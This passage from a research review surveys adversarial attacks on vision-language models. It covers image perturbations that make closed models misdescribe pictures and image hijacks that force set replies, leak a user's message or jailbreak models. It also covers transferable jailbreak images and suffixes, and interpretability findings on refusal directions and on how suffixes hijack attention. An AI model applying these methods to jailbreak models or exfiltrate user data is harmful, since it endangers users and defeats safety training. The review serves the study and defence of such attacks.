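The table gives results for a budget of 16/255 and 100 pairs of images. A similarity score of at least 0.3 counted as a success in all the tests. The first two rows are from the February 2026 version of the M-Attack-V2 paper and the last two are from a later version.

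| Attack | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | GPT-5: 98% | Claude 4.0: 8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 83% |
| M-Attack-V2 | GPT-5: 100% | Claude 4.0: 30% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% |
| VISTA, no queries to the closed model | GPT-5: 93% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 64% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 81% |
| VISTA, 121 queries per image | GPT-5: 97% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 70% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 85% |
| M-Attack | GPT-6 Astra: 40% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 85% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 88% |
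| M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6 Astra: 60% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 97% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 95% |

People mostly agreed with that threshold, although it sounds lenient. Three annotators judged 300 of the replies to VISTA images without seeing the scores. They counted 77.7% as matching the target, while the automatic measure counted 79.3%.

The models usually reported the gist of the target and missed some of its details. With M-Attack-V2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned at least a quarter of the target's keywords 99% of the time, but all of them only 48% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 69% and 20%.

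Small differences between these percentages mean little. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 58%, 72% and 76% of the time on GPT-6 Luna in three tests that appear to have the same settings. With 1,000 pairs instead of 100, its success rates were 53% on GPT-6 Astra and 88% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, somewhat lower than in the table.

A low success rate can also reflect a weak attack. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) introduces a method that succeeded 55.7% of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 25.0% for the best earlier method tested. The new method averaged 66.7% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

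Success also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. In one set of tests, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on GPT-6 Astra 13% of the time at 4/255, 44% at 8/255 and 68% at 16/255. Grok 4.7 was much easier to mislead, at 57%, 98% and 100% for the same budgets. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the version of VISTA that queries the closed model succeeded 5% of the time at 8/255 and 70% at 16/255. These attacks therefore work well on some models only when the perturbation is large enough that people can often spot it if they look for it.

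Extra reasoning did little to protect models from these attacks. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on GPT-5 at least 96% of the time at low, medium and high reasoning effort. OpenAI's o3 sometimes flagged an odd area and zoomed in on it, but still described something close to the attacker's target. A possible explanation is that the encoder's output is already wrong, so the model reasons about the wrong scene.

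### Preventing a correct description

All the attacks in the table are targeted, meaning they are designed to make the model give a particular wrong description. An untargeted attack only has to prevent a correct description, which is much easier.

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) tested attacks with full access to the image encoders of four small open models, using perturbation budgets of about 13/255, 26/255 and 51/255. Untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model, even at the smallest budget. Targeted attacks at that budget succeeded 41% of the time on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision.

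Targeted attacks on Phi-3.5-Vision succeeded about 2% of the time at every perturbation budget, and Zini and colleagues described the model as highly robust to them. However, the low rate may be due more to the attack than to the model. A budget of 51/255 allows every perturbation that 13/255 allows, and many more, so if quadrupling the budget does not help, the search is probably failing to find perturbations that exist. The attack ran for only 50 steps, and untargeted attacks on the same model succeeded 93% to 97% of the time.

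Higher accuracy on ordinary images does not always mean greater robustness to untargeted attacks. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* that Llama 3.2 Vision started with lower accuracy than LLaVA-1.5 but lost less of it under attack.

Untargeted attacks provide little evidence about which features a model uses, because they can succeed even if the resulting encoding is meaningless. A targeted perturbation has to make the encoder respond as if particular content were present, so if it also works on a different system, that is better evidence that the two systems use some of the same features.

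### Do closed models use similar encoders?

The simplest explanation for transfer is that closed models contain encoders much like the surrogates. Zhang, Ding and colleagues proposed this for OpenAI's models in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025). They used three CLIP encoders to compute perturbations, with a budget of 32/255, for 57 photographs that every model had recognised. They then asked each model whether the picture contained the original object, and counted a "no" as a success.

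The attack, which used CLIP encoders as stand-ins for the target models, succeeded on 92.9% of images with GPT-4o mini and 71.9% with GPT-5 mini, but on only 31.6% with Claude Opus 4 and 35.1% with Claude Haiku 3.5. Zhang and colleagues took this to suggest that OpenAI's encoder is very similar to open CLIP models. The rate for Claude Opus 4 was low because the CLIP encoders were poor stand-ins for it, not because it was especially robust. Refining the same images by querying it raised the success rate to 64.9%.

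*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* gives more detailed evidence because it also reports runs of M-Attack-V2 with different pairs of surrogates. DINOv2 is a family of encoders trained on images without captions or labels.

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
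| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two DINOv2 encoders, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |

For Claude 3.7, patch size mattered far more than encoder type. Claude may have used an encoder with large patches, or it may have processed images in a way that removed finer changes. Either way, transfer depended on a technical detail. We would not expect patch size to matter so much if transfer depended only on predictive patterns that any good network learns from photographs.

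In the DINOv2 row, however, perturbations computed on encoders that had never seen a caption worked on GPT-4o almost as often as those computed on CLIP. The transfer can therefore be explained without assuming that GPT-4o contains a close copy of CLIP or was trained on similar captions. This result also differs from the earlier finding that adversarial examples transfer poorly between small networks trained with labels and those trained without them. Encoders trained in quite different ways seem to share something that attackers can use, though it may be visible to people.

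M-Attack also now works better on Anthropic's model than on OpenAI's, the reverse of the earlier result. Between the two versions of the paper, its success rate fell from 98% on GPT-5 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, and rose from 8% on Claude 4.0 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers changed the language model that judged success, but this is unlikely to have moved the two companies' results so far in opposite directions. More likely, the companies changed their encoders or image processing, or OpenAI trained its models against such attacks. Neither company has published enough detail to tell.

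Adding DINOv2 and a small open vision-language model to the four CLIP surrogates raised M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 73%, so GPT-6 Astra still has something in common with open encoders. Encoder similarity probably explains part of the transfer to commercial models, especially why it varies so much between companies, but not all of it.

### Faint pictures of the target

Even if separately built models do respond to the same pattern, people may be able to recognise it, as with the target-like shapes in some amplified perturbations. In the M-Attack-V2 tests, these shapes were clearer in the successful attacks, which also tended to have a neat, central target.

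The design of these attacks may encourage such shapes, because a perturbation that has to fool several encoders across many different crops cannot rely much on the quirks of one network. An outline of an elephant would work on all of them. The attacks that transfer best may therefore be those that target features people also use, much as perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks transfer widely.

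Tests with processed images give mixed support to this idea. Moderate JPEG compression, which discards much of a picture's fine detail, lowered M-Attack-V2's success rate from 99% to 97% on GPT-4o and from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the effective pattern must be fairly coarse. Finer structure matters too, since averaging neighbouring pixels cut VISTA's success on GPT-5 from 94% to 56%. An image generator that added noise and then removed it, at its stronger setting, cut M-Attack-V2's success to 8% or less on three models, but this comes close to redrawing the picture.

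A successful perturbation need not resemble its target. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy altered a photograph of a butterfly on pink flowers so that a model reported a train in a rocky canyon. When they amplified the perturbation tenfold, its visible structure followed the butterfly's wings, the petals and the stem. This is partly because VISTA concentrates its changes on regions that matter to the original description. A faint train could still be mixed in with those changes.

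A direct test would be to show people the amplified perturbation alone and ask them to pick the target from several similar images. If they did no better than chance while closed models from several companies still reported the target, that would be good evidence that the models share features people do not perceive. If people could usually pick the target, the attack would work largely because models respond to a picture too faint for people to notice without amplification.

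## Image perturbations that control a model's responses

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy misled commercial models about what a picture showed, but the models still did what the user asked. Other perturbations can control the response, making a model ignore the question, send private text to a stranger or comply with a harmful request. Attacks that change how a model describes an image often work on closed commercial models, whereas attacks that control responses have mostly worked only on the models they were computed on. This difference needs explaining if separately built models share hidden patterns.

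### Image hijacks

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, distinguished changing the data in an image from hiding instructions in it. They called an image that controls a model's behaviour an image hijack. To make one, the attacker first decides how the model should answer each user message q, and writes the desired answer as B(q). The attack then searches for the image x that minimises

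Σ L(M(x, q), B(q)), summed over many messages q,

where M(x, q) is the model's output and L is larger when the model gives the desired answer a lower probability. The attacks on descriptions compare only the outputs of image encoders, but this search runs through the whole model, including the part that writes the reply.

The attacker can want the same answer to every message, such as an invitation to download a file from a malicious website, or an answer that depends on the message, such as a command that emails the user's text to the attacker. For a jailbreak, the attacker wants an opening that agrees to the request. To plant a false fact, the researchers gave the model a written instruction saying that the Eiffel Tower was now in Rome, recorded how it responded, and then looked for an image that produced the same responses without the instruction.

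They tested all four attacks on LLaVA, an open model that joins a CLIP encoder to Llama-2-13B-Chat, with messages that were not used in the search. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Perturbation budget | Set sentence | Leaked message | Harmful request | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2/255 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 4/255 | 94 | 80 | 76 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 99 | 73 | 92 | 5 |
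| 16/255 | 99 | 90 | 92 | 10 |
| 32/255 | 100 | 96 | 90 | 40 |

The false fact was much harder to plant. The test had only 20 questions, so 5% is a single answer. With no limit on the perturbation, the success rate reached 85%. The model then answered related questions consistently with the false fact, for instance naming the Tiber as the river beside the tower.

A gibberish suffix of 32 tokens, computed on the same model, succeeded on 82% of harmful requests, but it made the model produce the set sentence only 13.5% of the time and never made it leak the message. Most of the failures on the set sentence contained the sentence followed by stray tokens, which counted as failures because the researchers required an exact match.

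Bailey and colleagues' images worked with new messages because the search covered tens of thousands of messages. An image computed for one question often fails with another. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Attention Hijacking*, using the open model InternVL-2.5 and a perturbation budget of 16/255. A standard attack forced the exact target reply 92.8% of the time with the original question, 34.1% with rewordings of it and 3.5% with unrelated questions.

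When the attack failed, the model had gone back to relying on the text of the question. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the search that applies when the model gives image tokens, on average, less than 1.5 times as much attention as text tokens. (Attention is the weight a model gives each earlier token when it produces the next one.) The success rates rose to 97.8%, 97.1% and 95.7%. In a jailbreak test, images computed for one harmful request also worked on 94% of other harmful requests, compared with 4% for unaltered images. Like Bailey and colleagues' attack, this one requires full access to the model.

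### Failures to transfer

Bailey and colleagues found no transfer between LLaVA and BLIP-2, another open model, in either direction. They then optimized one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. With this image, LLaVA produced the target sentence 99.8% of the time and InstructBLIP 80.6% of the time, but BLIP-2 never did. The loss L on BLIP-2 still fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4, which means the target sentence became more probable, though not enough for the model to write it.

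In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test on more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built. The models combined different image encoders, including CLIP, with language models such as Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. The researchers attacked 30 models one at a time, running each search for 50,000 steps. Claude 3 Opus scored whether the replies to new requests were both harmful and useful to the person asking.

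Every attack worked on the model it was made for, typically within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. Almost none had any effect on another model, even one with the same image encoder or language model.

Schaeffer and colleagues then computed one image to jailbreak eight models at once, and repeated this with three different groups of eight. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

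Jailbreak images transferred only between nearly identical models, and usually only in part. Four of the models had the same encoder, the same language model and the same starting weights in the connector, a small network that passes the encoder's output to the language model. They differed only in whether their training included extra data. An image computed on one of them raised the score for harmful replies on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was computed on.

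Further training also weakened the attack. An image computed on a model after one pass through its training data scored 87.5% on that model. After three passes, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% for the same model without an attack.

In another variant, the researchers trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model. The jailbreak did not transfer to this variant at all, although it started from identical weights. When they attacked eight near copies together, the resulting image worked almost as well as possible on a ninth, unless the ninth was this variant. This suggests transfer depends heavily on how the connector passes images to the language model.

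But the connector cannot be the only obstacle to transfer. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) reports the same failure between Chameleon models, which process images and text together in one network from the start.

Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned an earlier report of transfer by Niu and colleagues, who counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success and did not report how often the models complied without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried one of the report's examples without the image, the target model gave almost the same harmful answer.

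They tentatively attribute the lack of transfer to the freedom that images give the attacker. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10^1,900,000 possible versions, while a 20-token suffix has about 10^90, so the search can easily find an image that fits the quirks of eight particular models. But attacks that change a model's description of an image also have enormous freedom. Even if each colour value can change by at most 16/255, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 10^200,000 permitted versions.

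The constraints an attacker puts on the search may matter more. M-Attack, for example, requires a perturbation to work across many random crops. Schaeffer and colleagues lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and said a different search might have given very different results.

### Transfer with a restricted search

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, introduced such a search, called UltraBreak. It randomly moves, rotates and rescales the pattern, and penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. It also rewards replies close in meaning to the desired one, instead of requiring exact tokens. When exact tokens were required, tiny changes to the restricted image made the loss jump up and down, so the search tended to get stuck. Rewarding similar meanings made the loss change more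 smoothly.

The researchers used Qwen2-VL-7B to compute a single image, starting from random noise. The result was a visible pattern rather than a faint perturbation of a photograph. They paired it with a written instruction that asked for steps and told the model to begin its reply with a set phrase. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, that succeeded with and without each part of the attack.

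| Target | Request alone | With the instruction | With the instruction and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (the surrogate) | 0.4 | 10.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 | 91.2 | 92.9 |

The image made a large difference on every model tested except LLaVA-1.6, where the written instruction accounted for nearly all of the attack's effect. The affected models included GLM-4.1V-9B, which comes from a different developer and model family than the surrogate. This is good evidence that image jailbreaks can transfer even when the attacker uses only one surrogate.

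The evidence from commercial models is weaker. The average success rate rose from 20% to 32.3%, with increases from 26% to 38.8% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. These are small models, and the researchers left out the most harmful requests. The comparison is also between the full attack and no attack, so part of the increase may come from the written instruction.

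*GPO-V* (2026) reports that jailbreak images also transfer between vision-language models that refine a whole reply gradually instead of writing it one token at a time. Its images succeeded in 65% to 72% of attempts on models other than the one they were computed on.

Cui and colleagues also removed parts of UltraBreak to see which ones mattered. Without the restrictions on the image, the attack still succeeded on 63.3% of AdvBench requests against the surrogate, but on only 2.3% against Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 9.4% against GLM-4.1V-9B. The researchers could see no structure in the unrestricted image, whereas the restricted one contained shapes resembling text. They suggest that these shapes transfer because vision-language models commonly learn to read text in pictures.

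### Rotated representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offered a more general explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Two networks can give the same answers while representing information differently internally. An attack on the input should then affect both, but an attack on one network's internal representation should not carry over to the other.

Suppose a network turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and computes its output as w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. A second network holds the same information in rotated form. Its internal list is Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is a rotation, and its weights are Qᵀw. Its output is

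(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x),

which is the same as the first network's output for every input. Any change to x therefore affects both networks equally.

Now suppose the attacker adds a change δ directly to the internal list. The first network's output moves by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). For a change of fixed size, the best attack on the first network points in the direction of w. The effect on the second network, as a share of the effect on the first, is then

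R = w · (Qw) / |w|²,

which is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated copy. In a space with many dimensions, a randomly rotated direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the original, so R is close to 0. It is also as likely to be negative as positive, which means that half the time the attack pushes the second network the wrong way.

The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is about √(2/(πH)). Many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters use lists of H = 4,096 numbers, which makes this average about 0.012. The expected size of the transferred effect is therefore about 1.2% of the original. The chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over is less than 3 in a billion.

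Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as the researchers acknowledge, so they tested the idea in three kinds of model.

The image classifiers were ten copies of ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, that differed only in their random starting weights. Perturbations of the input worked about as well, or slightly less well, on copies not used to create them as on the attacked copies. Perturbations of an internal layer worked on the attacked copies but rarely on others. Those applied to the first layer sometimes worked on other copies, possibly because the copies had not yet diverged much there.

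For language models, the internal attack was a soft prompt, 80 lists of numbers that the researchers fed into the model in place of tokens. Soft prompts computed on one of eight language models mostly had no effect on others that used lists of the same length. They did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, the original and copies fine-tuned for different lengths of time on three datasets. These versions represented the same text in nearly the same way, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. But the strength of the soft prompts varied greatly from one search to the next, which makes these results less certain. For attacks on the input, the researchers relied on the 2023 results for gibberish suffixes, but later tests have found much less transfer.

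Gupta and colleagues argue that an image given to a vision-language model acts like an attack on the model's internal representations, because the encoder and connector turn it into numbers particular to that model before it reaches the language model. To compare this with text attacks, they computed gibberish suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others. The suffixes' success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and were generally higher when the models shared a language model. These tests used no images, so they mainly repeat the test of text attacks on language models.

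In a more informative experiment, the researchers skipped the encoder and connector and directly optimised the numbers that the connector would normally pass to the language model. These attacks on an internal representation transferred where attacks on the pixels had failed, the reverse of what the simple rule predicts. The researchers attribute this to the language models representing information in similar enough ways, while the connectors do not. Immediately after the connector, no two of the models they compared represented the same pictures similarly.

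### Why false descriptions transfer more easily

The theory does not directly explain why attacks on descriptions transfer so well, since those perturbations pass through the same encoders and connectors as jailbreak images. Pixels are also inputs, so if two vision-language models gave the same answers to every possible picture, any altered picture would affect both equally, however differently they represented it. Since jailbreaks fail to transfer, the models must respond differently to those pictures. This can happen because training makes models agree about ordinary photographs but not about every pattern an attacker can construct.

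This suggests an explanation for the difference. When a perturbation makes an encoder respond as it would to a photograph of elephants, the rest of the model can process the result normally. Each model's connector has learned from real photographs how to pass on the presence of elephants, so it doesn't matter that models represent elephants differently. Ordinary photographs don't cause a model to email its user's message to a stranger, so an attacker who wants that result has to find an unusual encoder output that happens to cause it, and that output may not have the same effect in another model.

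A failed attempt by Bailey and colleagues fits this explanation. They tried to match an image's encoding to that of a written instruction, which would have been equivalent to an attack on descriptions, but could not get close enough to affect the model's behaviour.

The main exception is a picture of written words, which models learn to read. FigStep, a method that Cui and colleagues used for comparison, puts an unfinished list on a harmful topic into a picture and prompts the model to complete it. It needs a new picture for each request but no search for a perturbation. On five open models, it succeeded on 66.5% of requests on average, compared with 40.6% without an attack. The text-like shapes in UltraBreak's image may also work partly because models learn to read text in images.

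Gupta and colleagues list other differences between attacks that transfer and those that don't. One is that Schaeffer and colleagues wanted a single image to work for every request, which is harder than fooling a model about one picture. But *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) reports that a single perturbation can steer GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 towards the same false description of many different photographs. So the need to work on many inputs does not by itself prevent transfer.

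Attacks that aim for a false description also have a looser standard of success, because the output only has to roughly match the target, while Bailey and colleagues required an exact sentence. Safety training is another obstacle for jailbreaks, but it cannot explain why an attack meant to produce a harmless-sounding invitation to download a guide never transferred to BLIP-2.

### Shared weaknesses and shared features

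Schaeffer and colleagues found that images that jailbroke eight vision-language models at once did not often work on a ninth. This counts against the idea that all such models learned the same hidden pattern that makes them comply, since an image exploiting that pattern should often have worked on the ninth model too. The images look more like Nakkiran's bugs, with each image exploiting separate weaknesses in the eight models.

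However, the alien-features argument does not predict such a pattern, because it concerns features that help predict the right answer in ordinary data. Nothing in an ordinary photograph predicts whether a model should comply with a harmful request, so there is no obvious reason why separately trained models would learn a common signal for it. The failure of image jailbreaks to transfer is therefore weak evidence about whether models share non-human features for recognising objects. Attacks on descriptions are a better test of that.

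UltraBreak is more relevant because Cui and colleagues compared a visible pattern with one that looked structureless. Most of the transfer depended on the visible shapes, but the structureless image also had some effect on other models. Used with the written instruction, it raised the success rate on AdvBench from 10.4% to 27.7% on Qwen-VL-Chat, and from 2.1% to 9.4% on GLM-4.1V-9B. This smaller effect could come from a signal people cannot make out, or from faint shapes the researchers did not notice.

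## What happens inside a model under attack

When a noise-like image or suffix changes a model's response, we can't tell from its appearance alone whether the model is responding to a pattern people can't perceive. Interpretability researchers instead study the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They can now name many of the features they find there, which is relevant to the claim that models are opaque. Several teams have used the same methods on models under attack.

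### What researchers can read in large models

Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton and Lewis used on image classifiers, are also a standard tool for studying language models. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters.

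In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers used a different method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They calculated how a small change to one layer's activations, h, would change the model's final layer at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J for each layer. The expression

U · norm(J h)

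then gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, where norm rescales the numbers and U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activations make the model more likely to produce at some point, even if it never does.

These words often matched neither the input nor the next word of the output. When Sonnet 4.5 processed buggy code, the words indicated that it had detected the bug. When it processed the raw sequence of a protein, they described the protein's function, and when it processed suspicious search results, they indicated a prompt injection, meaning instructions planted for the model to follow. When the researchers suppressed this readable part of the activations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, so this part contributes to that reasoning.

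Other methods trace the steps behind a particular answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each active feature affects features in later layers and, through them, the output. They worked on an 18-layer model, and a companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

These results refute the strong form of the claim that models are opaque. Ilyas and colleagues expected explanations to be both understandable and faithful only if training built in human preferences about features. Developers have trained models to behave in ways people prefer, but not to use features people prefer, yet researchers can still extract many features that people understand. Some of the explanations are also at least partly faithful, since changing the features changes the model's behaviour.

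### What the explanations leave out

Nobody can yet explain such a network completely. Anthropic's summary of its tracing work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), said that the method captured only "a fraction of the total computation" even on short, simple prompts. Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human effort. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still judged that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour and are hard to scale to frontier models. Neither source gives a percentage.

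In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Karl Li (2026) found that public autoencoders for very small models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, left between 6% and 22% of the variation in activations unexplained.

A small share of the activations can still matter a great deal to the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) adds "error nodes" to its graphs, which carry whatever the extracted features miss. The researchers compared the graph's predictions with the model's using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Over ten samples, it averaged 0.0014 with the error nodes and 46.96 without them. A value that high means that the graph gave almost no probability to tokens that the model rated as likely. The named features therefore could not reproduce the model's behaviour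 on their own, but they may explain more of it than this value suggests, because small errors in early layers can grow as they pass through later ones.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out a more basic limit of attribution graphs, which is that they record how strongly one part of the network influenced another, but nobody can compute the output from them without running the original model. Explanations that look complete can also have gaps. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks that learned a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team explained the learned method in 2023, a second found that explanation incomplete in 2024, and a third found gaps in both in 2025.

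The unexplained part also matters for the claim of non-human features, because such features would probably be there. The available methods tend to find features that people can name. The method used on Sonnet 4.5 can return only single-token words, and most of the model's features lie outside the set it reads. Finding many readable features is therefore weak evidence of how many unreadable ones there are.

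### The refusal direction

Refusal is one of the internal features that researchers understand best. To find it, they run a model on n harmful requests and m harmless ones, record the activations a at the last token of each, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (1/n) Σ a_i (harmful) − (1/m) Σ a_j (harmless).

The result, v, is the refusal direction. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that subtracting it from a model's activations makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

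Suppose a layer has only two dimensions, and the average activations are (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, so their difference is v = (2, 0). A harmful request with activations (3, 2) has a refusal reading of 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6. If adding a suffix changes the activations to (1.5, 4), the reading falls to 3. The suffix also shifts the activations by 2 in the second dimension, which doesn't affect the reading.

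Ball and colleagues found that this push predicts whether a suffix will work on a new request. The table shows how much the odds of success rose when the push, or the similarity between the two requests, was one standard deviation larger. The last column gives the share of variation jointly explained by the push, the unrelated shift, and the refusal reading of the request before the suffix was added.

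| Model | Larger push | More similar requests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13 times | 1.9 times | 69% |
| Vicuna-13B | 18 times | 1.1 times | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35 times | 1.9 times | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6 times | 1.3 times | 19% |

Some of this correlation is unsurprising, because almost anything that stops a model refusing should lower the reading on the refusal direction, whatever the cause. A better test is to change the push deliberately. When the researchers altered the suffix search on Llama 3.2 to reward a larger push, the best setting raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, and some settings lowered it. Rewording requests to have a higher refusal reading made suffixes slightly less successful, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen2.5 and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. These results suggest that the push contributes to an attack's success, but they are much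 weaker than the correlations in the table.

### Suffixes that crowd out the request

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied how a suffix might lower the refusal reading. They focused on the template tokens, the fixed markers that chat software inserts between the user's message and the model's reply. They used GCG, the search method of Zou and colleagues, to compute 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

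Information can move from one token to a later one only through attention. The researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens, which made nearly all of them fail. Blocking attention from the suffix to the reply itself only occasionally made an attack fail. They also copied the attention output at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request, and in most cases the failed attack then succeeded.

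The suffix had some effect beyond getting the model to start with "Sure". When the researchers wrote an agreeable opening into the reply themselves, blocking attention to the template tokens still made more than 60% of attacks fail for most suffixes.

To measure how much a suffix dominates, they split the attention output y at the last template token into the parts that come from different earlier tokens. The suffix's share is

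(y_suffix · y) / |y|²,

and the shares of all the earlier tokens add up to 1. If y is (4, 0), of which the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), their shares are 0.75 and 0.25.

Successful GCG suffixes accounted for at least 1.5 times as much of the attention output as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak. In some layers, the suffixes accounted for nearly all of it, and the harmful request's share fell almost to nothing. This could plausibly explain the drop in the refusal reading, since the model has little basis for refusing when little information about the request reaches the tokens just before the reply.

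Suffixes with a larger share also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the layer where it was strongest. The same trend appeared among failed attacks, so a large share is not simply a consequence of success.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to suppress the effect. They ranked the attention links from the user's message to the template tokens by attention score and cut the strength of the top 1% to a tenth. The method requires neither retraining nor knowledge of which part of the message is the suffix. The table gives results in percent and includes MMLU (exam questions) and AlpacaEval (comparisons of answers to everyday instructions) as tests of ordinary usefulness.

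| Model | Attack success | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 56.7 → 55.7 | 65.6 → 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 57.5 → 56.9 | 35.2 → 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 |

Weakening the mechanism stopped most attacks and had little other effect, which is good evidence that the mechanism matters. The result is weaker evidence that the change would work as a defence, because the researchers had computed the suffixes on the unprotected models. An attacker who knew about the change could search for suffixes that spread their influence over more links.

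### Do extracted features survive small changes?

These studies of refusal and attention did not rely on sparse autoencoders. The features that sparse autoencoders extract seem to be unstable, which matters to anyone who wants to use them to describe an attack.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted GCG to attack sparse autoencoder features instead of the model's reply. They changed one token in short texts, most 5 to 30 tokens long, and counted how many of the most active features stayed the same. About 20% to 30% did after an adversarial change, compared with 66% to 73% after a word was replaced with a synonym. On Gemma2-9B, the researchers could also switch individual features on or off, succeeding with more than 60% of those they selected, and with about 90% when they tried only to switch them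 off.

The model's own activations seemed to change much less. The researchers trained simple classifiers on them to detect one broad property of each text, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attack, the classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. Li, Srinivas and colleagues concluded that the fragility lies mainly in the autoencoder rather than the model. That conclusion may be too strong, because one new word can change the meaning of a ten-word sentence without changing its broad category, and the autoencoder's features ought to change when the meaning does. The synonym test is stronger evidence, because swapping in synonyms should leave the meaning almost unchanged.

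The autoencoder's selection rule could explain part of the instability. In Karl Li's experiments, one public autoencoder kept the 16 highest-scoring features out of 32,768, and the best of the rejected features usually scored just below the cutoff, so a slight change in the scores can swap one feature for another. Setting a single feature to zero changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected in 74% to 89% of cases. Standard attribution graphs treat the selection as fixed, so they omit these changes. A corrected graph cut the typical error in predicting the next layer's features from 74% to 12% of the true change. In a grammar test, however, the corrected graph was worse at predicting the model's output. The swapped features implied a larger change than the model had actually made, so some of what looks like a change in the model's features is a product of the autoencoder.

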